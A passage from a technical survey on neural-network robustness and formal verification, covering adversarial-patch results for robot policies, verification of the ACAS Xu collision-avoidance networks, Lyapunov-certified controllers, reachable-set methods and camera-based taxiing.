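| No retraining | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary image distortions | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
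| Patches added to normal recordings | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Situations reached under attack | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Each training run was tested on only 26 Long and 28 Goal episodes, so the small differences between the last two rows are not meaningful. Recordings of situations reached under attack gave no clear advantage over adding patches to normal recordings. The delay made a much larger difference. The researchers switched to the retrained policy at a fixed time, but a real system would need an alarm to detect the attack and would have only a second or so to respond.

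As with image classifiers, these success rates are upper limits, since a patch optimised against the retrained policy could lower them.

### Whether more data and larger models help against both failures

More varied training data has reduced failures under ordinary changes. It raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with changed viewpoints from 55.6% to 92.8%. Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 on recordings from both tidy and randomised scenes in RoboTwin, a simulated set of tasks for two-armed robots, and its success rates in the two kinds of scene differed by less than one percentage point.

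This kind of variety did not protect against patches in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Retraining on distorted images left success under attack at 7.7% on the Long tasks, while retraining on adversarial patches raised it to between 41% and 49%. The distortions changed qualities such as colour and brightness, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from more relevant variety, such as random patches or cluttered tables. Still, random variation would almost never produce an optimised patch.

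There is less evidence on model size. Ma and colleagues built ABot-M0 on vision-language models from one family with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Average success on RoboTwin was 80.6%, 84.1%, 85.5% and 83.8%, respectively. The 9-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 4-billion-parameter one, although it took 29% more computing time to train. They trained each size only once, so part of the difference could be chance. The comparison included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether larger models resist patches better.

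Policies that score well on ordinary tasks are not necessarily more resistant to patches. The three world-action models that Liu and colleagues tested, all from 2026, completed 95.5% to 99% of the tasks without a patch. With the optimised patch, all three did worse than OpenVLA-OFT, which is from 2025. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the patch was made for a world-action model and may work best on policies of that type. But π0, which is older and not a world-action model, did worst.

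## Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft: what verification found

Most of the robustness figures so far came from a search for failures, and a better search could have lowered them. Verification removes that doubt, but only for a precise specification of what the system must or must never do and under which conditions. A verification tool tries to prove that the specification holds for every allowed input, or to find a counterexample, an input that violates it. One of the most popular test cases is a set of small networks that determine how an unmanned aircraft should turn when another aircraft comes close.

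### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much memory for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Everything below concerns this public prototype, not the fielded system.

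Each network has five inputs:

- the distance ρ to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the angle θ at which the intruder lies, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading ψ, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed v_own
- the intruder's speed v_int

Two further quantities determine which of 45 networks the system uses: the previous advice, with five possibilities, and the time τ until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude, rounded to one of nine values. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

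The network scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

### One specification

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks. One of them requires that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". In symbols, for every input with

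1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,  v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960,

the scores must satisfy

s(clear) > min[ s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right) ].

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. A counterexample is an input within these ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the five inputs vary continuously, so simulations can't cover every combination, and a proof has to deal with whole ranges of inputs at once.

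### Bounds worked out by hand

A very small network shows how this works. Let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want an upper bound on y.

Interval arithmetic computes the range of each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

Straight-line bounds are functions of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line joining its end points, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1 on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the sum's exact maximum. Bound propagation passes such bounds from layer to layer up to the output.

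Splitting treats x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 as separate cases. In each case, every unit is either always zero or always equal to its input, so the network is linear. It outputs −x in the first case and x in the second, and both are at most 1.

Straight-line bounds aren't always exact. For example, y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) peaks at 0.5 over the same range. The first unit again lies below (x + 1)/2. The network subtracts the second unit, so we need a line below it, and k(x − 0.5) works for any k between 0 and 1. The best choice, k = 0.25, gives an upper bound of 0.75. If we split the range at zero, both units are zero on the left. On the right, the first unit equals x, and k = 0.5 gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5.

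| Method | Limit for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | Limit for ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | 1 |
| Straight-line bounds | 1 | 0.75 |
| Splitting at zero, then straight lines | 1 | 0.5 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0.5 |

We therefore need to split only one unit to prove that the second function never exceeds 0.6. The straight line is enough for the other unit.

### Why the worst case is hopeless

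A ReLU network is linear apart from its ReLUs, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) notes that standard linear programming handles the linear part easily. Verification is hard because each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to avoid this growth for every network. NP-complete means that the problem is as hard as any whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves all of those. Here, a counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it.

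To show that finding one is hard, the proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. With n clauses, the sum of these expressions reaches n only if every clause holds. A tool that can decide whether the network's output ever reaches n has solved the puzzle.

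The inputs must also stay at 0 or 1. One way to ensure this is to require that x − ReLU(2x − 1) equal zero for each input x, since between 0 and 1 this happens only at the two ends. (The expression that Katz and colleagues printed for this step also accepts x = 0.5, but the result stands.)

### How tools avoid most of the cases

A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easier in other cases. Leading tools use branch and bound, which combines bounds with splitting. The tool first computes bounds over the whole allowed input range and stops if they prove the specification. Otherwise it splits one ReLU, or the range of one input, computes tighter bounds for each half, and continues only with the halves that are still undecided.

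A split also tightens the limits on other units, so that many can be in only one of their two states. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, worked somewhat differently but gained from the same effect. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

### The first proofs

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove the head-on specification for all 42 networks they tested. The proofs took 7.8 hours and 52,080 splits in total.

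Other specifications were harder to verify. One requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away, and proving this for a single network took 50 hours. Another forbids advising strong turns when the aircraft are well separated in altitude, and Reluplex timed out on it.

The tool also found counterexamples. When the previous advice was a weak left turn and the altitude gap was large, one network should have repeated that advice or answered "clear of conflict", but for at least one input it did neither. Simulations had already shown a disagreement with the lookup table there, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

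A counterexample can mean that the specification needs changing, rather than the network. Another specification required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

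Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to look for adversarial inputs around five chosen points. At one point, they found an adversarial input within a perturbation limit of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. At another, they proved that none exists within 0.1. That proof took four hours, compared with six seconds for a limit of 0.01, because a wider range leaves more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive.

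### What tools can handle in 2026

Developers of verification tools have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) lists seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) lists thirteen. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation and splitting on a graphics processor. Two researchers created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the help of an AI coding assistant.

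The ACAS Xu networks are now easy for the best tools to check. The competition included 186 problems drawn from the original ten specifications, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved them all, proving that the specification held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The problems covered the specification that had taken Reluplex 50 hours and the one it never finished.

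Splitting makes a large difference on the same problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 specifications that hold.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on networks of different sizes. "Solved" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved |
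|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units in a fixed state. The transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and every pixel may change by 1/255. No network in the competition was close in size to OpenVLA, the robot-arm policy described earlier, which has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

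Proof is also a much stricter standard than surviving attacks. One group of problems uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. At a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the better of two such networks had a certified accuracy of 35.5%, meaning that it labelled that share of test images correctly and a tool proved that no allowed change would alter those labels. A different network holds the record for accuracy under attack at the same limit, 75.28%. Some of the gap may be real fragility that attacks have missed, and some arises because training a network to be easy to verify lowers its accuracy. The two figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

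Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, because it is exposed only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN solved, and nobody contradicted it. But ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its transformer proofs need checking. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also invalidate proofs, including the stability proofs that some controllers are trained with.

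### Correct advice that comes too late

Proving that the network satisfies the head-on specification would not show that the aircraft is safe. The specification applies when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time, and engineers count anything closer than 500 feet at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision.

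Whether aircraft collide depends on the advice given in the preceding minute. The system runs in a closed loop, so each piece of advice affects both the next input and which of the 45 networks the system uses next. A specification for a single network does not cover the safety of the whole loop.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole control loop is safe. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, the limit of the system's range, and is unsafe if it ever leads to a near mid-air collision.

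The verification used assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the sensors are perfect. The aircraft also flies at constant speed, receives new advice every second, and follows it exactly and immediately, flying straight on when the advice is "clear of conflict". These assumptions make a proof less useful, because real flights are messier, but they make a counterexample more damaging, because it can't be attributed to noise or delay.

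The method changes the system slightly by rounding the positions, speeds and heading before they reach the network. Each network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, and the search can simply run it on each one it needs. It works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the collision states into small cells. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells.
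2. For each cell, compute exactly where the two aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last piece of advice.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which the system would really have given that advice.
4. Repeat from the states that remain, until either none are left or one of them lies outside the system's range.

If no states are left for any cell, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets back to a valid starting state, the researchers replay the encounter without rounding. If that replay is safe, they make the rounding finer and search again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a real failure of the original, unrounded system.

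Working backwards takes less computation because collisions make up a small part of all possible states. The alternative is to work forwards and compute the reachable set, which is every state the system can arrive at from its starting states. Other researchers had done this for a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, with both speeds fixed, and needed 227 hours of processor time. With the same fixed speeds, the backward search on the larger ACAS Xu networks took 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two hours of processor time. The comparison somewhat favours the backward search, because that search analysed a rounded system.

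### The unsafe encounters

With the full range of speeds, the search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and replays without rounding confirmed the failure. In one encounter, the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away, and the two end up 309 feet apart. A longer range might prevent this, although the networks would probably need retraining.

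Another encounter is more worrying because the system's advice causes the danger. An intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the aircraft flies at 114. The aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path, and the published starting state implies that the intruder would pass about 4,300 feet away if the aircraft flew straight on. But after seven seconds the system advises a right turn, and it keeps the aircraft turning right for most of a minute, through almost 90 degrees. This brings the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the distance between them falls to 254 feet.

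A third failure takes 159 seconds and involves fairly ordinary speeds, about 120 km/h for the aircraft and 430 km/h for the intruder. Shortly before the near-collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle θ, one of the network's inputs, jumps across its whole range from −π to π, although the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure. If so, a small Lipschitz constant for the network would not be enough to prevent the failure, because the jump is already present in the input.

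### Where a proof succeeded

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved that the rounded system is safe in this range for every allowed intruder speed. The proof used finer rounding, to 250 feet and 50 feet per second, covered 3.7 million cells, and took 32 minutes.

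The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the search found a near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. The two aircraft start at different altitudes and reach the same altitude 75 seconds later, when they are 498.5 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot limit.

The proved range, about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, is of limited practical use because airliners normally cruise more slowly. The proof also applies only to an aircraft that carries the rounded version. It checks the distance once per second, but two aircraft approaching at 2,000 feet per second could cross the entire danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

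Still, rounding could make certification easier. A rounded network behaves like a large lookup table, similar to the one the networks replaced, but needs far less memory. The method only has to run the network, so the network's size and type hardly matter. But it only works with a small number of inputs, because each added input multiplies the number of cells. This makes it impractical to round every pixel of a camera image, such as those used to guide a taxiing aircraft.

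### What 150 million simulations missed

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would have done under the same ideal assumptions. They ran 150 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million with the altitudes converging. They chose starting positions, headings and speeds at random from the whole operating range.

When the aircraft were at the same altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 was unsafe, so even a modest test would reveal a problem. When their altitudes were converging, only about seven of the 150 million encounters were unsafe. A test of 1.5 million encounters, the number engineers had used before, would have about a 93% chance of finding no unsafe ones.

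The simulations also gave a misleading picture of where the danger lies.

| Unsafe encounters found | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft, converging altitudes | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

When both aircraft were at the same altitude, every unsafe encounter in the simulations involved an intruder flying at more than 1,000 km/h. The failure at ordinary speeds, which matters most for everyday flying, never appeared. An engineer who relied on the simulations might therefore conclude that only very fast intruders are dangerous.

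Unlike the backward search, simulation can estimate how often failures occur. The rates above are not accident rates, because real traffic isn't spread evenly over all speeds and angles. Earlier evaluations drew encounters from models of real flights, included sensor errors, and compared the number of near-collisions with and without the system. This is a sensible way to measure the overall benefit, but a system that prevents many near-collisions can still cause one that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter with the intruder approaching from behind.

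## Controllers trained together with a stability proof

Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to replace a lookup table, and the search for proofs came afterwards. A controller may be easier to verify if engineers train it with a proof as a goal from the start. Researchers have tried this mainly on small simulated machines with known physics, such as a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. The drone's six state variables are its horizontal position, height and tilt, and the speed at which each changes. Its controller has to make it hover at a chosen point.

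### A function that only falls

The proof rests on a Lyapunov function, a formula V that assigns a number to every state, much like an energy. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path that the controlled machine can take. For a machine that moves in steps, the usual condition is

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x(t)),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% per step, so less than 1% of it is left after 50 steps. For a machine that moves continuously, the condition is that dV/dt is negative everywhere except at the target.

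The cubic machine described earlier, dx/dt = x³ + u, shows how this works. Its ReLU controller learned from an expert between x = −2 and x = 2. With V = x²,

dV/dt = 2x·(x³ + u).

For x between 0 and 2, the network pushes towards zero at least as hard as the expert's −2x³, so x³ + u is at most −x³ and V falls. Beyond 2, x³ + u equals x³ − 18.5x + 21, which stays negative until x is about 3.55. For example, dV/dt is −45 at x = 3 and +88 at x = 4. The same argument applies to negative x. This proves, without simulation, that the machine returns to zero from any start with |x| below about 3.55.

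With several state variables, the machine could leave a box of states even if V falls everywhere inside it. The proof therefore covers a set of states in which V is below some threshold ρ. If this set lies inside the box, the machine can't leave the set, because V would have to rise.

Requiring the whole set to fit inside the box can exclude much of the box from the proof. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two state variables. Every state in a square returns to the centre, but the older method proves this only for the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of it. With six state variables, the largest ball would cover only 8% of the box. Yang and colleagues instead let the box cut off part of the set and require the next state to stay inside the box.

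### Training with counterexamples

Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao popularised the idea of training a controller and V together in 2019, according to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026). During training, they used a general-purpose solver to find states that broke the Lyapunov conditions. Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with a much cheaper gradient search, like those used to attack image classifiers. Their formula for V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever its parameters, so training only has to make it fall. The cycle runs as follows:

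1. Choose a small box of states around the target, and set ρ from the lowest value of V that the search finds on the box's edge.
2. Start from many random states in the box and follow the gradient towards the worst violations. A violation is a state with V below ρ from which V falls too little or the machine leaves the box.
3. Add these counterexamples to the data.
4. Adjust the controller and V to reduce the violations at all the states collected so far.
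5. Repeat, gradually enlarging the box.

The training error also includes a penalty for leaving chosen states outside the proved region. Without such a term, training could satisfy the conditions by shrinking the region to almost nothing. Another penalty keeps the weights small, which tends to lower the Lipschitz constant and make verification easier. After training, the verifier α,β-CROWN checks every state in the box and searches for the largest ρ for which it can prove the conditions.

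In the cubic example, a search up to x = 4 might return x = 3.8, where the network's push is 49.3 but the machine's own motion is 54.9. If training raises the push there to 60 by adding a breakpoint at x = 2, the proved region grows from 3.55 to about 4.04. The counterexample adds information missing from the expert's recordings, but only because the trainer knows the machine's equation.

Even after training removes every counterexample a search can find, a verifier may be unable to finish the proof because its bounds are too loose. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train directly on the verifier's bounds. They divide the box into subregions, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and adjust the networks to lower it. They split subregions that remain unproved in two. For the drone, the number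 of subregions grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training. By the end, 95.6% of them needed no further splitting, and the verifier started from this division instead of the whole box.

### What researchers have proved

Yang and colleagues also trained a drone controller that measures its surroundings with six laser beams instead of receiving the exact state. A second network estimates the state, so the proof has to cover four state variables and the error in the estimate of each.

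*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) covers continuous time, where proofs are harder because the verifier has to bound the product of V's slope and the machine's motion, and straight-line bounds on products are loose. The table compares the three groups' results.

| Simulated machine | Dimensions | Work | Result | Time for the proof |
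|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in a plane, in steps | 6 | Yang and colleagues | Returns to hover | 1.1 hours |
| Same drone | 6 | Shi and colleagues | Returns to hover, from a region 16 times larger | 49 seconds |
| Drone with laser beams, in steps | 8 | Yang and colleagues | Returns to level flight | 8.9 hours |
| Same drone | 8 | Shi and colleagues | Returns to level flight, from a region 164 times larger | 0.8 hours |
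| Pole on a cart, continuous | 4 | Li and colleagues | Reaches a small set around the target and stays there | 21 hours |
| Drone in a plane, continuous | 6 | Li and colleagues | Never leaves a certain set | 58 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions, continuous | 12 | Li and colleagues | No proof | – |

Even the larger region that Shi and colleagues proved for the six-variable drone fills only about 1% of the box. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a six-dimensional box with sides 46% as long would also fill only about 1%.

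For the 12-variable drone, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million flights from their estimated region, and all of them reached the target. A longer gradient search could still often find states where V didn't fall. This V therefore doesn't prove stability, but the drone wouldn't necessarily crash from those states, since V can rise briefly on a path that ends at the target.

The proved region can also be smaller than the one in which the controller works. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a solver certified a controller that holds an iron ball in mid-air with a magnet, a system with three state variables. The Lyapunov function V decreased over a larger set of states than the certified region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) enlarges the proved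 region step by step without retraining, and tests this on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) trains the controller so that the machine behaves like an artificial system whose stability is built in.

### Following every possible state forward

A Lyapunov function proves that a machine settles at a target, but many specifications require something else, such as reaching a parking space without touching a wall. For these, a verifier can compute forward reachable sets. It takes all the allowed starting states and works out where the machine could be after one step, then two, and so on. If no set touches the wall and one of them lies entirely inside the parking space, the specification holds.

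Exact sets are too complicated to compute, so the verifier uses simpler shapes that contain them. The excess grows for two reasons, one of which is lost correlation. For example, the deviation of the vehicle described at the start, with x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) and u = −0.7·x, halves at every step. A verifier that bounds the vehicle's motion and the controller's action separately ignores that both depend on the same x. It has to allow for the worst combination, which multiplies its bound by 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 at every step. After ten steps, the true deviation is less than a thousandth of its starting value, but the verifier's bound is 613 times that value.

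The other reason is wrapping. If a square set turns by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright square around it has sides 1.41 times as long. If the verifier wraps the set this way at every step and carries the larger square forward, the sides grow 32-fold in ten steps, although the true set never grows.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces the first problem by treating the whole run as one large computation, with a copy of the controller and the physics for every time step. Its September 2026 tool can then split the problem anywhere in that computation, for example by dividing the possible states at step 15 or fixing whether a particular ReLU is active at that step. With the same number of splits, splitting at intermediate steps gave final sets about 30% to 40% smaller than splitting only the starting states.

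The tool handled 10 of 12 standard problems. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold, and computed reachable sets for the four problems whose specifications are false. The best competing tool handled eight of the 12 problems. The first tool still encloses each reachable set in a box, while the competing tool uses more flexible shapes and was faster on three problems involving turning vehicles. No tool solved the 12-variable drone problem.

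### Repairing a controller where the proof fails

When a proof fails, retraining changes the policy everywhere and may introduce new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents a more targeted method for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one fixed action to each.

The method computes reachable sets forward until one could lead to an unsafe state, then searches for other actions that would avoid it. If no action helps, as when a car is already going too fast to brake before an obstacle, the method goes back one step and searches for an action that keeps the machine safe for one step longer, going back further if necessary. Avoiding different dangers may require different actions in the same cell, so the method also has to find a combination of actions that avoids them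 all. The patch changes only the selected cells.

Kresse and colleagues proved that the procedure always stops and that any controller it certifies is safe under the assumed physics, at least up to the time limit of the analysis. The guarantee has no time limit if every state reachable at one step was already reachable at the step before. They repaired unsafe controllers for adaptive cruise control, docking and a car. The procedure can stop without an answer because it overestimates the set of reachable states, which may then include unsafe states that the controller would never reach.

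### What a proof assumes

All these proofs rely on equations for the machine that may be wrong. If the cubic machine's own motion is 20% stronger than assumed, so that dx/dt = 1.2x³ + u, the same controller works only up to x = 3.14, and a state that starts at 3.3, inside the proved region, diverges. A proof can allow for such errors if we know how large they can be. At x = 3, the controller moves the state back at a rate of 7.5, so any smaller error in dx/dt is harmless there. At x = 3.5, the margin is only 0.9. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* describes earlier work that used Lipschitz constants in this way to extend a proof from a learned model to the real machine.

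Another simplification is to replace continuous motion with short straight steps, as Akinwande and colleagues do, following the benchmark organisers' guidelines. If the cubic machine starts at x = 4, a step of 0.1 time units takes it to 5.1, but the real machine would have passed every finite value by then. A proof about the stepwise version could therefore certify that the machine stays within a limit of 6 when the real machine exceeds it.

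A proof can also cover disturbances up to a stated limit. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for machines that move in steps. If the controller lowers V by at least κV in each step and a disturbance raises it by at most v, the machine stays in the region as long as v is at most κρ. This holds because at the region's edge, where V = ρ, the controller removes at least as much as the disturbance adds. Even within this limit, a constant disturbance may keep the machine from ever settling at the target, and the proof doesn't cover disturbances above the limit. For the cubic machine, a steady push of more than 9.6 drives the state out of the region even from x = 0.

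Sensor errors have a similar effect, so a stability proof doesn't by itself protect against adversarial inputs. If the cubic machine is at x = 3.5 and its sensor reads 0.05 too low, the controller's push falls from 43.75 to 42.8, just below the 42.9 it has to overcome, and the machine runs away. The proofs for the drone with laser beams allow for a wrong initial estimate of the state but assume that the beams measure distances exactly.

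The proof gives no guarantee outside the proved region, and a collision or a gust of wind can push a machine out of it. But V is a formula, so a runtime monitor can evaluate it at every step and raise an alarm when V exceeds ρ. The monitor relies on an estimate of the machine's state, so errors in that estimate can cause missed or false alarms.

The proof itself can also contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that the software behind an earlier proof for a six-variable aircraft had skipped parts of the box. When they corrected the software, the training no longer worked. Li and colleagues (2025) report that two earlier continuous-time methods failed to make the controller output the right action at the target. The machine therefore couldn't rest there, so the claim that it would settle was invalid.

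### Rounding

Rounding errors matter most near the target, where V and its decrease at each step both approach zero. The 2026 tutorial therefore allows a small tolerance, 10⁻⁶ in its example with κ = 0.1. The condition becomes V(x(t+1)) ≤ 0.9·V(x(t)) + 10⁻⁶, which guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵. With V = x², the machine comes within about 0.003 of the target but may not reach it.

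Tolerances had allowed two tools in the annual verification competition to give opposite answers and both be marked correct. Suppose a specification requires an output below 1, and the largest possible output is 0.99995. A tool that proves the specification holds is correct. But if the organisers accept counterexamples within 0.0001 of the limit, a tool that returns the input with output 0.99995 as a counterexample is also marked correct.

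Under the new rule for 2026, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification's limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of the software. If the output misses the exact condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers can't use that counterexample to declare another tool's proof wrong. The rule prevents contradictory answers from both counting as established. The organisers' own run is still rounded, so a borderline case might come out differently on another computer. A robot's processor may also round differently from the verifier.

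### Prospects for large policies

The strongest reason for optimism is that a network's size matters less than one might expect. Verifiers can already handle some narrow specifications for image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters. Training on the verifier's bounds made the proof for the six-variable drone 80 times faster and enlarged the region it covers. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, compute reachable sets fast enough to use them while a robot plans. They report evaluations in up to 72 dimensions and a test in which a real robot pushed a T-shaped object. Their method avoids long predictions by planning a short way ahead and replanning from the latest measurement. The guarantees cover only short plans under a model of the machine, and don't show that the machine will eventually settle.

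The number of state variables is a greater obstacle. Shi and colleagues' verifier examined 154 million subregions for the drone with six variables and 2.7 billion for the one with eight, as many as if each variable were divided into 23 and 15 pieces respectively. At 15 pieces each, 12 variables would need about 10¹⁴ subregions, and the 48 inputs of the simpler walking policy would need more than 10⁵⁶. Faster computers can't make up for that growth. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the network's internal signals as well as on the state, which might avoid some of it, but they haven't tested this for these proofs. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* calls verification in many dimensions an open challenge for the whole field.

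The networks in these proofs have also been small. The drone problems in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) combine a shallow ReLU controller with a quadratic formula for V. Every proof in this section also needs equations for everything the policy might touch and a precise description of the states that count as success. A policy that tidies a kitchen from camera images lacks both.

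When a machine can't be proved safe, a statistical guarantee may be the best available. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from a target to find the states from which a simulated car can safely reach it. It trains the controller to stay within those states, then uses test runs to estimate how reliably the controller does so. This guarantee applies to future runs that resemble the test runs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who looks for cases where the controller fails.

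Proofs therefore seem more likely for small controllers inside larger systems than for large policies as a whole. A robot arm could use a large network to choose where the gripper should go, and a small controller with a stability proof to move it there. The proof would guarantee that the gripper reaches the chosen position, even if the large network chose the wrong one.

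## An aircraft that taxis by camera: proofs about images and monitors in operation

The controllers with stability proofs receive a few measurements, such as speeds or laser distances. A controller that steers by camera receives hundreds or thousands of brightness values, and a proof about it has to cover every image the camera might produce. Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway from a camera image. TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system, and researchers have built several versions of it.

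### From a picture to a steering angle

TaxiNet outputs two numbers. The crosstrack error p is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ is the angle in degrees between its nose and the centreline. A simple rule then sets the steering angle, also in degrees:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft 5 m to one side of the centreline and pointing straight down the runway therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre. The usual test simulates a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s, which must stay within 10 m of the centreline.

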